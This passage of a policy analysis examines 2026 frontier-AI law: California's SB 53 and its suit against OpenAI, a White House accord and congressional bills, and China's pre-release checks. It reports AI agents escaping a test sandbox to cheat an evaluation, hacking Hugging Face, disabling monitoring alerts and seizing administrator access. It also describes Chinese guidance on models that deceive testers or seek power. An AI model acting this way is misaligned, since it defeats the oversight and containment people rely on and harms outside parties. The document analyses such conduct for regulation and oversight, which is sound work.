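Disclosure still partly worked. A small group with no legal powers compared two documents that OpenAI had published and found an apparent contradiction within days. SB 53 helped make that possible. Enforcement stopped before anyone decided who was right. The episode also showed that companies have a perverse incentive to write vague frameworks, because it is harder to accuse them of breaking one. A court could reduce this incentive by interpreting unclear promises against the company that wrote them, as courts often do with contracts.

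### Why the break-ins fell outside the law

The state said that the Hugging Face hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, as Pho relates. The statute's definition of a "critical safety incident" explains why. It has four parts:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm
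- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

OpenAI clearly lost control of its models in July, but the third part did not apply because nobody was killed or hurt. The damage was also far from catastrophic. The fourth part comes closest to applying, because it doesn't require an injury. But the models were trying to find a way to cheat on an internal evaluation, and OpenAI could argue that they broke through a technical barrier without deceiving anyone, or that the episode did not show a higher risk of catastrophe.

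A later discovery fits the fourth part better. In early October, OpenAI reported that AI agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). Whether OpenAI had to tell the state would depend on how the agents did it and how much it raised the risk.

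Wiener told Pho that choosing the narrower law had been a mistake. SB 1047 would probably have worked better here, because its definition of an incident included a model acting on its own without a user's request, if this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. A multi-day cyberattack on another company seems to fit that definition fairly well, although OpenAI could also have disputed whether the attack raised that risk. Reporting the attack would not have prevented it, so SB 1047's security and shutdown duties, which would have applied before training began, might have mattered more.

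OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier, asked California to close part of the gap. In a post on 21 August, it proposed that developers should have to monitor models for potential serious incidents while training or evaluating them, and should strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the first major AI company to call for changes to the law.

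Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could become a "moat" around established companies, because smaller rivals would struggle to pay for the staff and technology. He also thought the protections might be necessary. OpenAI has said that its own improvements took substantial engineering work and delayed its research, so the burden is real. But the concern about smaller rivals is weak as long as the duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. It would become serious if California lowered that threshold.

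A better objection is that the proposal is narrow. It defines a serious incident as one in which a model could get past a third party's security and expose that party's confidential information. California alleges that OpenAI's agents also attacked the company's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems. That would not count, although for public safety a model that takes over its developer's systems is at least as worrying as one that reads somebody else's files. The proposed cybersecurity duty might still help to prevent such an attack.

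The proposal came ten days before the California legislature's 2026 deadline for passing bills, so any amendment will have to wait until 2027. Newsom, who vetoed SB 1047, leaves office in January.

### From a subpoena to a lawsuit

On 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and counterparts in other states wrote to the company, objecting that it had failed to confirm that its supposedly isolated test environment was isolated. California opened a formal investigation, and Attorney General Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued the company about seven weeks later.

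The title page of the complaint names the Unfair Competition Law (section 17200 of California's Business and Professions Code), which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and section 3494 of the Civil Code, on public nuisances. It does not name SB 53. Because the Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" practices, California's prosecutors can use it to bring claims based on breaches of other laws, so a breach of SB 53 could in principle support such a claim. But the allegations that open the complaint do not depend on SB 53.

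Under the first statute, the case is mainly about deception. California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested dangerous models under strict control and constant oversight, while it deliberately left out or removed the safeguards it builds into its released products. In the weeks before the attack, the company allegedly ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's resources. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. This is quite close to the kind of breach SB 53 prohibits, at least if those policies were part of the published framework.

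In the nuisance claim, Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone who depends on a computer connected to the internet, and that the public should not have to pay for protection against a company's experiments.

He is asking the court for civil penalties, an injunction and "abatement", an order to remove the nuisance. Boone reported that he also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices he considers unlawful. These remedies may explain his choice of statutes, because SB 53 provides for fines but does not expressly allow a court to order changes. The maximum penalty under the Unfair Competition Law is only $2,500 per violation, although there can be thousands of violations when a company has misled many customers. For a company of OpenAI's size, an order to change how it tests models would probably matter much more than a fine under either law.

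OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit seemed to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards, published detailed technical and independent reports, and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals. He also said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. The complaint, however, alleges that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

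The first part of OpenAI's reply has some merit as a criticism of policy, because an order against one developer would not bind Anthropic or Meta, which disclosed similar incidents. But it is a weak legal defence, since a company usually can't excuse a dangerous practice by showing that its competitors do the same. A court can resolve the dispute about the subpoenas. A lawsuit gives the state a right to documents and sworn testimony under a judge's supervision, and that access may be the suit's most useful result. SB 53 gives California no comparable access to a developer's internal information.

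The deception claim looks easier to prove than the nuisance claim, because the court can compare OpenAI's public statements with its internal records. To prove a public nuisance, California has to show that the interference with the public is both substantial and unreasonable. OpenAI can answer that the actual damage was limited and that testing dangerous abilities is a safety measure. The state's best response is that it objects to how OpenAI ran the tests, and that the company could have run them in a properly sealed environment.

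Such cases can also take many years. Several California cities and counties sued lead paint makers under public nuisance law in a case that began in 2000 and ended with a $305 million settlement in 2019. Frontier models change greatly in a small fraction of that time. A preliminary injunction or an early settlement could bring changes much sooner, and OpenAI has some reason to settle if it wants to avoid handing over years of internal messages.

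Private groups are trying the same approach. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX as defendants, so the objection about singling out one company does not apply. The consumer group Public Citizen and two other organisations joined the complaint in November. But private plaintiffs cannot collect civil penalties under this law, and they have to show that the defendants' conduct cost them money or property, which may be difficult for advocacy groups.

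OpenAI was already facing lawsuits from at least eight states over alleged harm to children and adults who used ChatGPT. Florida's attorney general sued in June, alleging that the company had released ChatGPT without knowing whether it was safe, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026). States are using general consumer protection and nuisance laws against AI companies more than they are using the new AI statutes. These general laws are flexible, and judges and prosecutors know them well, but they mostly apply after something has gone wrong and don't specify in advance how secure a developer's test environment has to be.

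### Does disclosure make anyone safer?

Critics of laws like SB 53 object that a company can faithfully follow a thin safety plan while its models become more dangerous. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law sets a very low floor, because companies basically have to choose a plan, be honest about it and not violate it.

Defenders reply that legislators don't yet know which stricter rules would work and will find out through disclosure. In 2025, the expert group convened by Newsom outlined a "trust but verify" approach based on this idea.

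The first year of SB 53 gave mixed results by that standard. Published frameworks let outsiders spot the apparent problem with GPT-5.3-Codex. But SB 53 did not require companies to report the year's most informative safety incidents, and legislators learned about them because companies chose to publish them. Without auditors or inspectors, California has in practice relied heavily on trusting companies and has verified little of what they say.

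Ziosi and colleagues accept much of this in their Carnegie report. They write that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". They want California to build its capacity to evaluate models, ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research. They also argue that early implementation decisions will shape the system for years, including decisions about which companies the law covers, how much detail a framework must contain, and how officials sort incident reports by urgency. The level of detail seems especially important after the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. If a framework specified which test result triggers which safeguard, outsiders could check it and the company would find it much harder to reinterpret.

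However, using disclosures to punish companies may leave regulators with fewer disclosures to learn from. Bonta's lawsuit relies partly on OpenAI's own publications, including its October report about agents that disabled monitoring and a November research paper that found more capable models are harder to supervise. A lawyer advising another developer might now recommend publishing less. Mandatory reporting is the obvious remedy, because staying silent would then break the law, but it works only for incidents that the law covers.

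From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the incidents reported to it, without naming the companies. The first summary may leave out the break-ins that led the state to sue, unless developers report more than the law requires.

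## The US federal government: a voluntary accord and competing bills

No federal law requires an AI company to test its frontier models, keep them contained or report accidents with them. President Trump has tried to stop the states from setting such rules, and in September 2026 the White House accepted promises from six companies. Members of Congress from both parties have drafted bills that would turn similar promises into law, but none had passed by early December. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, which should bring much tougher questioning of AI companies, but a safety law will still need either the president's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

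### The order against state AI laws

After the Senate rejected preemption 99 to 1, Trump tried to achieve some of it without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. He directed the Attorney General to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered onerous. States with such laws could lose part of their federal broadband money. He also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules.

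An executive order can direct federal agencies but cannot repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade a judge that a law is unconstitutional or conflicts with federal law. A conflict is hard to show because Congress has passed no frontier AI law. The task force could argue that state rules burden commerce between states, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 2023, when pork producers challenged California's rules on how farmers in other states keep their pigs. A free speech argument may be stronger. The order singles out laws that compel developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, and California's SB 53 consists mostly of disclosure duties. However, courts often let governments require businesses to disclose factual safety information.

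The order does not seem to have deterred the states that cared most about frontier models. Illinois adopted its law seven months later. In December 2026 California's law was still in force, and New York was about to apply its own.

### From a private rulebook to a public accord

The administration chose voluntary review for frontier models. Its June 2026 order invited developers to offer the government early access. On 4 August, officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House to clear up confusion about the government's approach. But according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026), the government did not publish its framework for frontier models, and smaller AI companies were unhappy about this.

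Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and its allies asked for the framework's publication in September. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they argued that Congress needed to see the framework while working on its own rules. Secrecy also weakens the framework, because a company risks little by breaking a promise that outsiders have never read.

Trump saw no need for new laws. In mid-September he called the industry's warnings about AI a "hoax" and wrote that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). The Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said the companies could police themselves.

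On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The White House calls it the Accord on Super Intelligence, because Trump ordered federal agencies the same day to call AI "Super Intelligence". The six companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

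### What the six companies promised

The accord has four parts, quoted at length in *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (Free Press Journal, 2026). It originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies agreed on some deadlines with the administration's AI task force, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

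| Part | What each company promised | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release, and make sure they do not hack other systems | Roadmap by 31 December 2026, minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
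| Outside auditor or evaluator | Have an independent body assess whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Have independent directors oversee the work and receive the auditors' reports | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The accord applies during training and explicitly names hacking, so it fits the summer's break-ins better than the EU's AI Act, which has a research exemption, or SB 53, which usually requires a report only if someone is hurt. It also includes an outside audit, which California and New York both dropped from their laws.

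The White House announced no way of enforcing the accord's commitments, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump called them "morally binding". In practice, no public body decides whether a company has kept its word. The auditors report to the company's own board, and a company that breaks its commitments doesn't have to pay or change anything.

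The December deadlines help a little. In January, anyone can ask each company who its auditor is, and a missing auditor is much easier to notice than a weak safety control. Semafor, which first reported the deadlines, said the meeting added "heft" to the accord, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). But the companies will hire their auditors a month before they have to adopt the standards the auditors would check, and, as Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

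A moral promise can still have some legal force if a company misleads people about it. California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies heavily on what the company told the public about its testing. A developer that advertised independent audits and then kept its auditor away from the important records could face a similar claim. The law firm WilmerHale seems to see this risk. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), it advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, and to make sure those commitments match what they tell Congress and regulators.

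Supporters see the accord as a reasonable start. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called it "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation, though one that leaves questions open. Trump told reporters that it is very hard for an outsider to get into such complex models. That difficulty is a decent reason to let companies do much of the technical work but a poor one for leaving the work unchecked, since complexity also makes it harder for the public to spot a broken promise.

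The accord's backers disagree about whether it is enough. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the problem as largely solved, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg also described it as a start. The accord includes a clause acknowledging that it may eventually make sense to put the measures into law, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

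### How companies kept earlier promises

AI companies have made such promises to the White House before. In July 2023, seven of them accepted eight voluntary commitments under President Biden, including outside testing, protection of model weights, and public reports on what their models could do. Nine more companies joined later.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, 2025) scored all 16 companies by checking each one's public record against detailed criteria based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Companies scored worst on the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

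The scoring covered only what companies had disclosed, so a company that scored zero may still have protected its weights and had good reasons not to describe its security in public. Some of the 16, such as Adobe and Palantir, were also not building frontier models. The study is therefore better evidence about whether outsiders could verify the promises than about how companies behaved. That is still a problem for enforcement, because two years after a public ceremony at the White House, nobody outside most of these companies could tell whether they had kept a promise to protect their most dangerous models from theft. The 2026 accord could easily have the same problem, because the companies did not promise to publish their auditors' findings.

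The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were easier to check, because the signatories promised to publish a safety framework by a summit in Paris in February 2025. Later that year METR, a group that evaluates frontier models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks, out of 20 signatories. xAI published a draft in time and planned to update it within three months, but released the new version in August 2025, about three months late. It faced no penalty, and neither did the companies that ignored the commitments. Still, the commitments achieved something, because most of the leading developers wrote a framework before any American law required one.

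### What existing law can reach

The Justice Department has explained how it would use the criminal power that Trump mentioned. On 3 December Attorney General Todd Blanche sent federal prosecutors a nine-page memo on how to judge the safeguards of companies that develop or use AI. The memo creates no new duties, and the department emphasised that it would not become a "general regulator" of AI (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*). The department said in its announcement that it wanted to make its treatment of companies predictable (Department of Justice, 2026).

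Using AI does not change what counts as a crime, so a company cannot escape liability by giving a criminal task to a machine. A system's unexpected behaviour does not by itself make its owner a criminal. Prosecutors still have to show that responsible people had the state of mind that the offence requires, according to Robinson (2026), in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*. For some offences, it is enough to show that those people deliberately avoided learning the facts.

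An accident like the Hugging Face break-in is hard to prosecute under the main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which generally applies to people who intentionally or knowingly enter a computer without permission. An engineer whose model unexpectedly gets out of a test has probably done neither. Prosecutors would have a better case if managers knew that agents were breaking into other companies' systems and let them continue. Basu cites a September New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the attacks. But ignoring a warning about weak security is closer to carelessness than to intent.

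The memo may do more good by changing what companies record. Blanche told prosecutors to ask whether a company's records reliably show what people instructed an AI system to do and what the system did, and whether it was reasonable to choose a service that stores no prompts or outputs. A company that expects these questions has a reason to keep logs, which would help anyone who later investigates an incident. It also has some reason to look for problems early and report them, because prosecutors may count both in its favour. But no company has to keep any particular record, and prosecutors will ask these questions only when they are investigating a possible crime.

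Blanche also pointed to the False Claims Act, under which the government can recover three times its losses from anyone who cheats it out of money. Private citizens can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of what it recovers. If an AI company lied about its safety work to win a federal contract, an employee who knew could have a strong financial reason to report it. SB 53 protects whistleblowers but offers them no such reward.

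Consumer law reaches further than criminal law because it does not require proof of intent. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, including false claims about safety. It usually can't fine a company for a first offence under this general ban, but it can obtain an order and seek large penalties if the company violates that order. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating an earlier order on privacy. An FTC order could therefore make a voluntary safety promise binding, if the commission chose to use its power this way. Duball noticed that when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, but not the FTC.

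Private lawsuits may test the law sooner. Duball reports that the plaintiffs in a class action over the Hugging Face break-in are suing OpenAI under California's computer fraud statute and argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence.

### The bills in Congress

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have led the most developed attempt at a federal safety law. On 4 June, they and two other members from each party published a 269-page draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Its main duties resemble SB 53's. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally.

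The draft went beyond SB 53 on audits and penalties. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that large developers would have to hire auditors licensed by a centre in the Commerce Department, who would check them twice a year. The centre's director could ask for extra audits and would receive the reports. The accord's auditors need no licence and answer to the company's board, so a developer unhappy with a critical auditor could look for a friendlier one. The draft's penalty of up to $1 million per day would give a company a reason to fix a problem quickly, since a year of violations could cost $365 million. SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation.

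On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, the same six members introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). One of them, the Indiana Republican Erin Houchin, cited the break-in in her statement, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the bill's duties, which depend on the developer's size and include risk frameworks, independent audits and incident reports. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bill's text from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, also defines spending on AI development. If the final size tiers count spending as well as revenue, the law could cover the well-funded start-ups that the state laws largely miss.

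The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce restrict a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. No American government now has such an emergency power over frontier models. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Each violation would carry a penalty of up to $10 million per day, and wilful violations would be crimes, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). However, this power would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on such grounds, a limit that might reassure companies that fear arbitrary orders.

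Other members would give the job to different departments. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, want the Energy Department to test advanced models for dangers including loss of control. Their bill, introduced in September 2025, would forbid developers to release such models unless they take part in the testing programme. This is close to requiring approval before release, but developers would not necessarily have to pass the tests. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, want powerful models to have a "kill switch" and would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns.

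| Bill | Main duty | Enforcer | Penalty | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June draft | Publish a risk framework, undergo audits twice a year | Commerce Department and state attorneys general | Up to $1 million per day | Overrides laws on developing models for three years |
| FRONTIER Act | Manage risks, undergo audits and report incidents, depending on size | Commerce Department | Up to $10 million per violation per day under the emergency power | Bars new state duties on catastrophic frontier risks |
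| Hawley and Blumenthal | Take part in federal testing before release | Energy Department | At least $1 million per day | No preemption |

The choice of department matters because each has different experience and priorities. The Energy Department runs the national laboratories that design nuclear weapons, so it has experience with secret and dangerous tests. Trahan prefers the Commerce Department because she wants safety work done in public view, not "buried inside the national security apparatus". But the Commerce Department's main purpose is to help American business grow, which could make it reluctant to delay a leading company's product. The centre that would license auditors has also changed its name twice since it began as the US AI Safety Institute, and WilmerHale expects Congress to ask whether recent staff changes have weakened it.

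None of these bills got far in 2026. The FRONTIER Act was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no later action. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who co-sponsored it, pushed for a committee session in September and wanted to add rules on containing models, according to Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026). Roll Call found that by mid-September no AI safety bill had enough support to reach a vote of the full House or Senate. The Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, was still working on an unpublished bill with the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar, and doubted it would gain much support.

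Any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### The price of preemption

Preemption divides people who agree that the country needs federal rules. Scott Peters, a California Democrat who supports the FRONTIER Act, wants clear national standards instead of a "fifty-state patchwork". Brad Carson, ARI's president, called the June draft's preemption a "generational mistake", saying it would turn a minimum standard into a maximum and stop states from responding to new harms.

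For frontier safety, the patchwork argument is rather weak so far. Only three states have such laws, and they cover almost the same companies, so a developer that writes a good framework for one state can probably use most of it in the others. A better argument for a federal law is that the federal government can do things a state can't, such as testing a model against classified knowledge of weapons or restricting it nationwide. But Congress could create these powers without overriding state laws. The bills include preemption mainly because it makes them more attractive to companies and to Republicans who dislike state regulation.

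How much power the states would lose depends on each bill's wording. Trahan's office said that state attorneys general could enforce the June draft's federal standards, so the main duties in existing state laws would have continued as federal ones. California's lawsuit against OpenAI would probably have survived too, because it rests on general state laws and the draft overrode only laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The FRONTIER Act's effect is less clear. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning catastrophic risks from frontier AI, and OpenAI could argue that a court order to change its testing would be such an obligation.

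The states' biggest loss would be the ability to correct their own mistakes. With preemption in force, only Congress could close a gap like the one the summer's incidents exposed in SB 53. This loss would be less serious under a three-year limit than under a permanent ban, but three years is a long time in a field where ChatGPT is only four years old.

### What a Democratic Congress can and cannot do

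Democrats won the November midterm elections. WilmerHale put them at 256 seats to 169 in the House and 55 to 44 in the Senate, with a few seats still undecided. They will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills come to a vote. They can also block federal preemption of state AI laws, which makes those laws considerably safer from Congress, though not from the Justice Department's task force.

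Passing a safety law is much harder. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so 55 Democrats would need at least five Republicans. A simple majority of senators could abolish this practice, but Trump could still veto the bill until his term ends in January 2029. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of those voting in each chamber, which is 290 representatives and 67 senators if every member votes. On WilmerHale's count, Democrats would then need about 34 Republicans in the House and 12 in the Senate. Hawley's bill shows that some Republicans want binding rules, but nothing suggests that so many would defy their president over them.

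Democrats could add AI rules to a bill the president needs, such as the annual defence or spending bill. Trump would have to accept the rules or reject the whole package. But such bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and negotiators often drop controversial additions to get the bills passed. A special budget procedure avoids the 60-vote requirement, but it applies only to measures that mainly concern spending and taxes, so a safety duty would probably not qualify.

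A bargain seems more likely than a confrontation to produce a law. Trump wants to override state AI laws, and the accord he signed allows for later legislation, so he might sign a bill that made its four parts binding and preempted the states' frontier laws. In return, Democrats could demand licensed auditors, incident reports and serious fines. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has not ruled out such a deal. She opposes preemption if the federal standard is too weak, and she wants independent testing. The FRONTIER Act already roughly resembles this bargain, but Democrats now have less reason to accept it on its July terms, because the state laws they would give up are more secure than they were and a president elected in 2028 might sign something stronger.

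Congressional committees can investigate without such a bargain. They can demand documents and question executives under oath, and WilmerHale expects the new majorities to examine how companies test models before release and monitor them afterwards, and how federal agencies oversee AI. This could partly make up for the lack of a federal regulator, because a committee could obtain internal records about the summer's incidents that neither SB 53 nor the accord obliges companies to hand over. If a company refused, Congress could hold it in contempt, but the Justice Department would decide whether to prosecute. A committee also cannot fine a developer or order it to fix anything, but it could publish its findings, and state attorneys general could use that evidence in court.

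## China's checks before release, with South Korea and Britain for contrast

China has required a state check before release since August 2023, a step that the White House considered and dropped in 2026. A company that wants to offer a chatbot or an image generator to the Chinese public must file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, and show that it meets safety requirements. These requirements are mostly about forbidden content. They do not cover whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or could itself break out of a test environment, and China's rules on those dangers are still mostly guidance.

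### How a company gets a service approved

The legal basis for China's checks is Article 17 of the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. It requires providers of services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms. In practice, this covers almost any public chatbot. The Measures do not apply to a model that a company develops or uses without offering it to the public in mainland China.

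The company first checks its own product by screening the training data, compiling banks of test questions, running the model through them and writing up the results. It then files the algorithm with the central CAC and the generative AI service with the CAC's provincial office, as Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) of the law firm Fangda Partners explain in *Cybersecurity 2026*. An app that only calls a model someone else has already filed needs a simpler registration with the local office. Once an app is online, it must display the name and number of the filed or registered service it uses.

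A filing is nominally just a notification under Chinese law, but in practice it works much like an approval, because officials can send an application back. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that the CAC's local offices were themselves putting batches of questions to companies' models. An employee of one company said that it had failed the first time for unclear reasons and that the whole process took months. Baidu, the search company, presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only at the end of August, once the authorities had cleared it.

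The number of filed services rose from 64 in December 2023 (Cui, 2025, China Daily) to 748 at the end of 2025 (MLex, *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025*, 2026). The latest count is 1,245 services by 31 October 2026, plus 955 registered apps and functions (Cyberspace Administration of China, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）*, 2026).

### Test questions and pass marks

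A document published in March 2024 first set out the technical requirements. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes it as the yardstick for the Article 17 assessment. Since November 2025, a national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), has covered the same topics in more detail. It specifies how large the tests must be and what counts as a pass.

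| Test | Minimum size | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 4,000 items of each type (such as text or images) checked by hand, 10% of the data checked by software | 96% acceptable by hand, 98% by software |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 | 90% free of all 31 listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of 500 | Refuses at most 5% |

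Eight of the 31 risks concern "socialist core values". They include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system and harming the national image, but also promoting terrorism or violence. Nine more are forms of discrimination. Most of the rest are commercial violations, such as copyright infringement, or violations of people's rights, such as privacy. *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that some of the risks in the 2024 document are recognised internationally, while others are specific to Chinese censorship.

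The last test in the table guards against the easiest way to make a chatbot politically safe, which is to have it refuse every political question. The questions it should answer must cover China's political system, history and culture, so a company has to train its model to give acceptable answers on these topics. HRIC (2026), a campaign group for human rights in China, says political requirements are increasingly built into the design of AI systems.

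None of the 31 risks is about biological weapons, cyberattacks or models that evade control. The pass mark would not suit such risks either, because a model can give 100 bad answers to 1,000 questions and still pass. That may be tolerable for biased or inaccurate answers, but a single correct set of instructions for making a pathogen more contagious could be enough to cause a disaster.

A few other requirements are closer to what Western frontier laws cover. Providers must regularly check for backdoors, which are hidden ways to manipulate a model, and keep their training systems separate from those that serve users. They must also repeat their safety assessment after an important update.

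The standard is formally only a recommendation, but a company that needs to pass the filing process can hardly ignore it. CSET's translators consider it unclear how enforceable the stricter parts are when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so often. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft the standard. They know the technology, but they also had an interest in setting pass marks that their own models could reach.

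### What the regulator punishes

The CAC also acts against services once they are online. In July 2026 it announced that the first phase of a campaign against misuse of AI had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products and removed over six million pieces of illegal information, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Merits & Tree. The first phase of a similar campaign in 2025 dealt with about 3,500 products. "Dealt with" can mean anything from a correction to a removal, so these totals do not show how many services were removed.

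In 2024 a district office in Chongqing found that an AI writing website had produced prohibited content, and made it suspend its text generator for 15 days. Since September 2025, providers have had to label AI-generated content, and China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) cites these rules as a main reason enforcement intensified in 2026. That year the CAC sanctioned several apps for labelling violations, including the video editor Jianying and the image and video generator Jimeng AI, according to Mills (2026), in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*. Both belong to ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, so the regulator sanctions large firms too.

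The check also covers personal data and minors. A provider must get people's consent before training a model on their personal information, and must let users opt out of having their inputs used for training, for instance in no more than four clicks. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*, providers of "deep synthesis" services, which generate or alter content such as images and voices, must verify users' real identities. If a service is suitable for minors, guardians must be able to limit how long a child uses it. Separate rules for AI services that imitate human companions took effect in July 2026, and by the end of October at least one such service had completed the filing.

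### Loss of control is still a matter for guidance

Chinese officials do discuss the dangers that the content test leaves out. On 14 September 2026 TC260, a national standards committee, issued the third version of its AI safety framework, drawn up under the CAC's guidance, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes models that gain system permissions without authorisation, deceive their testers and hide what they can do. It also mentions models that broke out of isolation to improve their test scores and intruded into real external systems, which closely matches what OpenAI disclosed in July. The committee warns that AI has begun to improve itself at an accelerating pace, and that people may fail to predict or control where this leads.

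The 2024 version already included a scenario in which AI copies itself and seeks power, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Both earlier versions also warned that AI could make knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, read the second version as a statement of how China's technical experts and policy advisers understand the risks. Since then, President Xi Jinping has said that AI should "always remain under human control".

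But a company that ignores the framework breaks no law. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar in Beijing, told China Daily (*Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary*, 2026) that the document is not mandatory, although regulators may follow it when they supervise AI products. Guidelines issued in May 2026 are more specific, calling on developers of AI agents to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. General laws against hacking apply to anyone who uses AI for a cyberattack, but they do not specify how a developer should test or contain a dangerous model.

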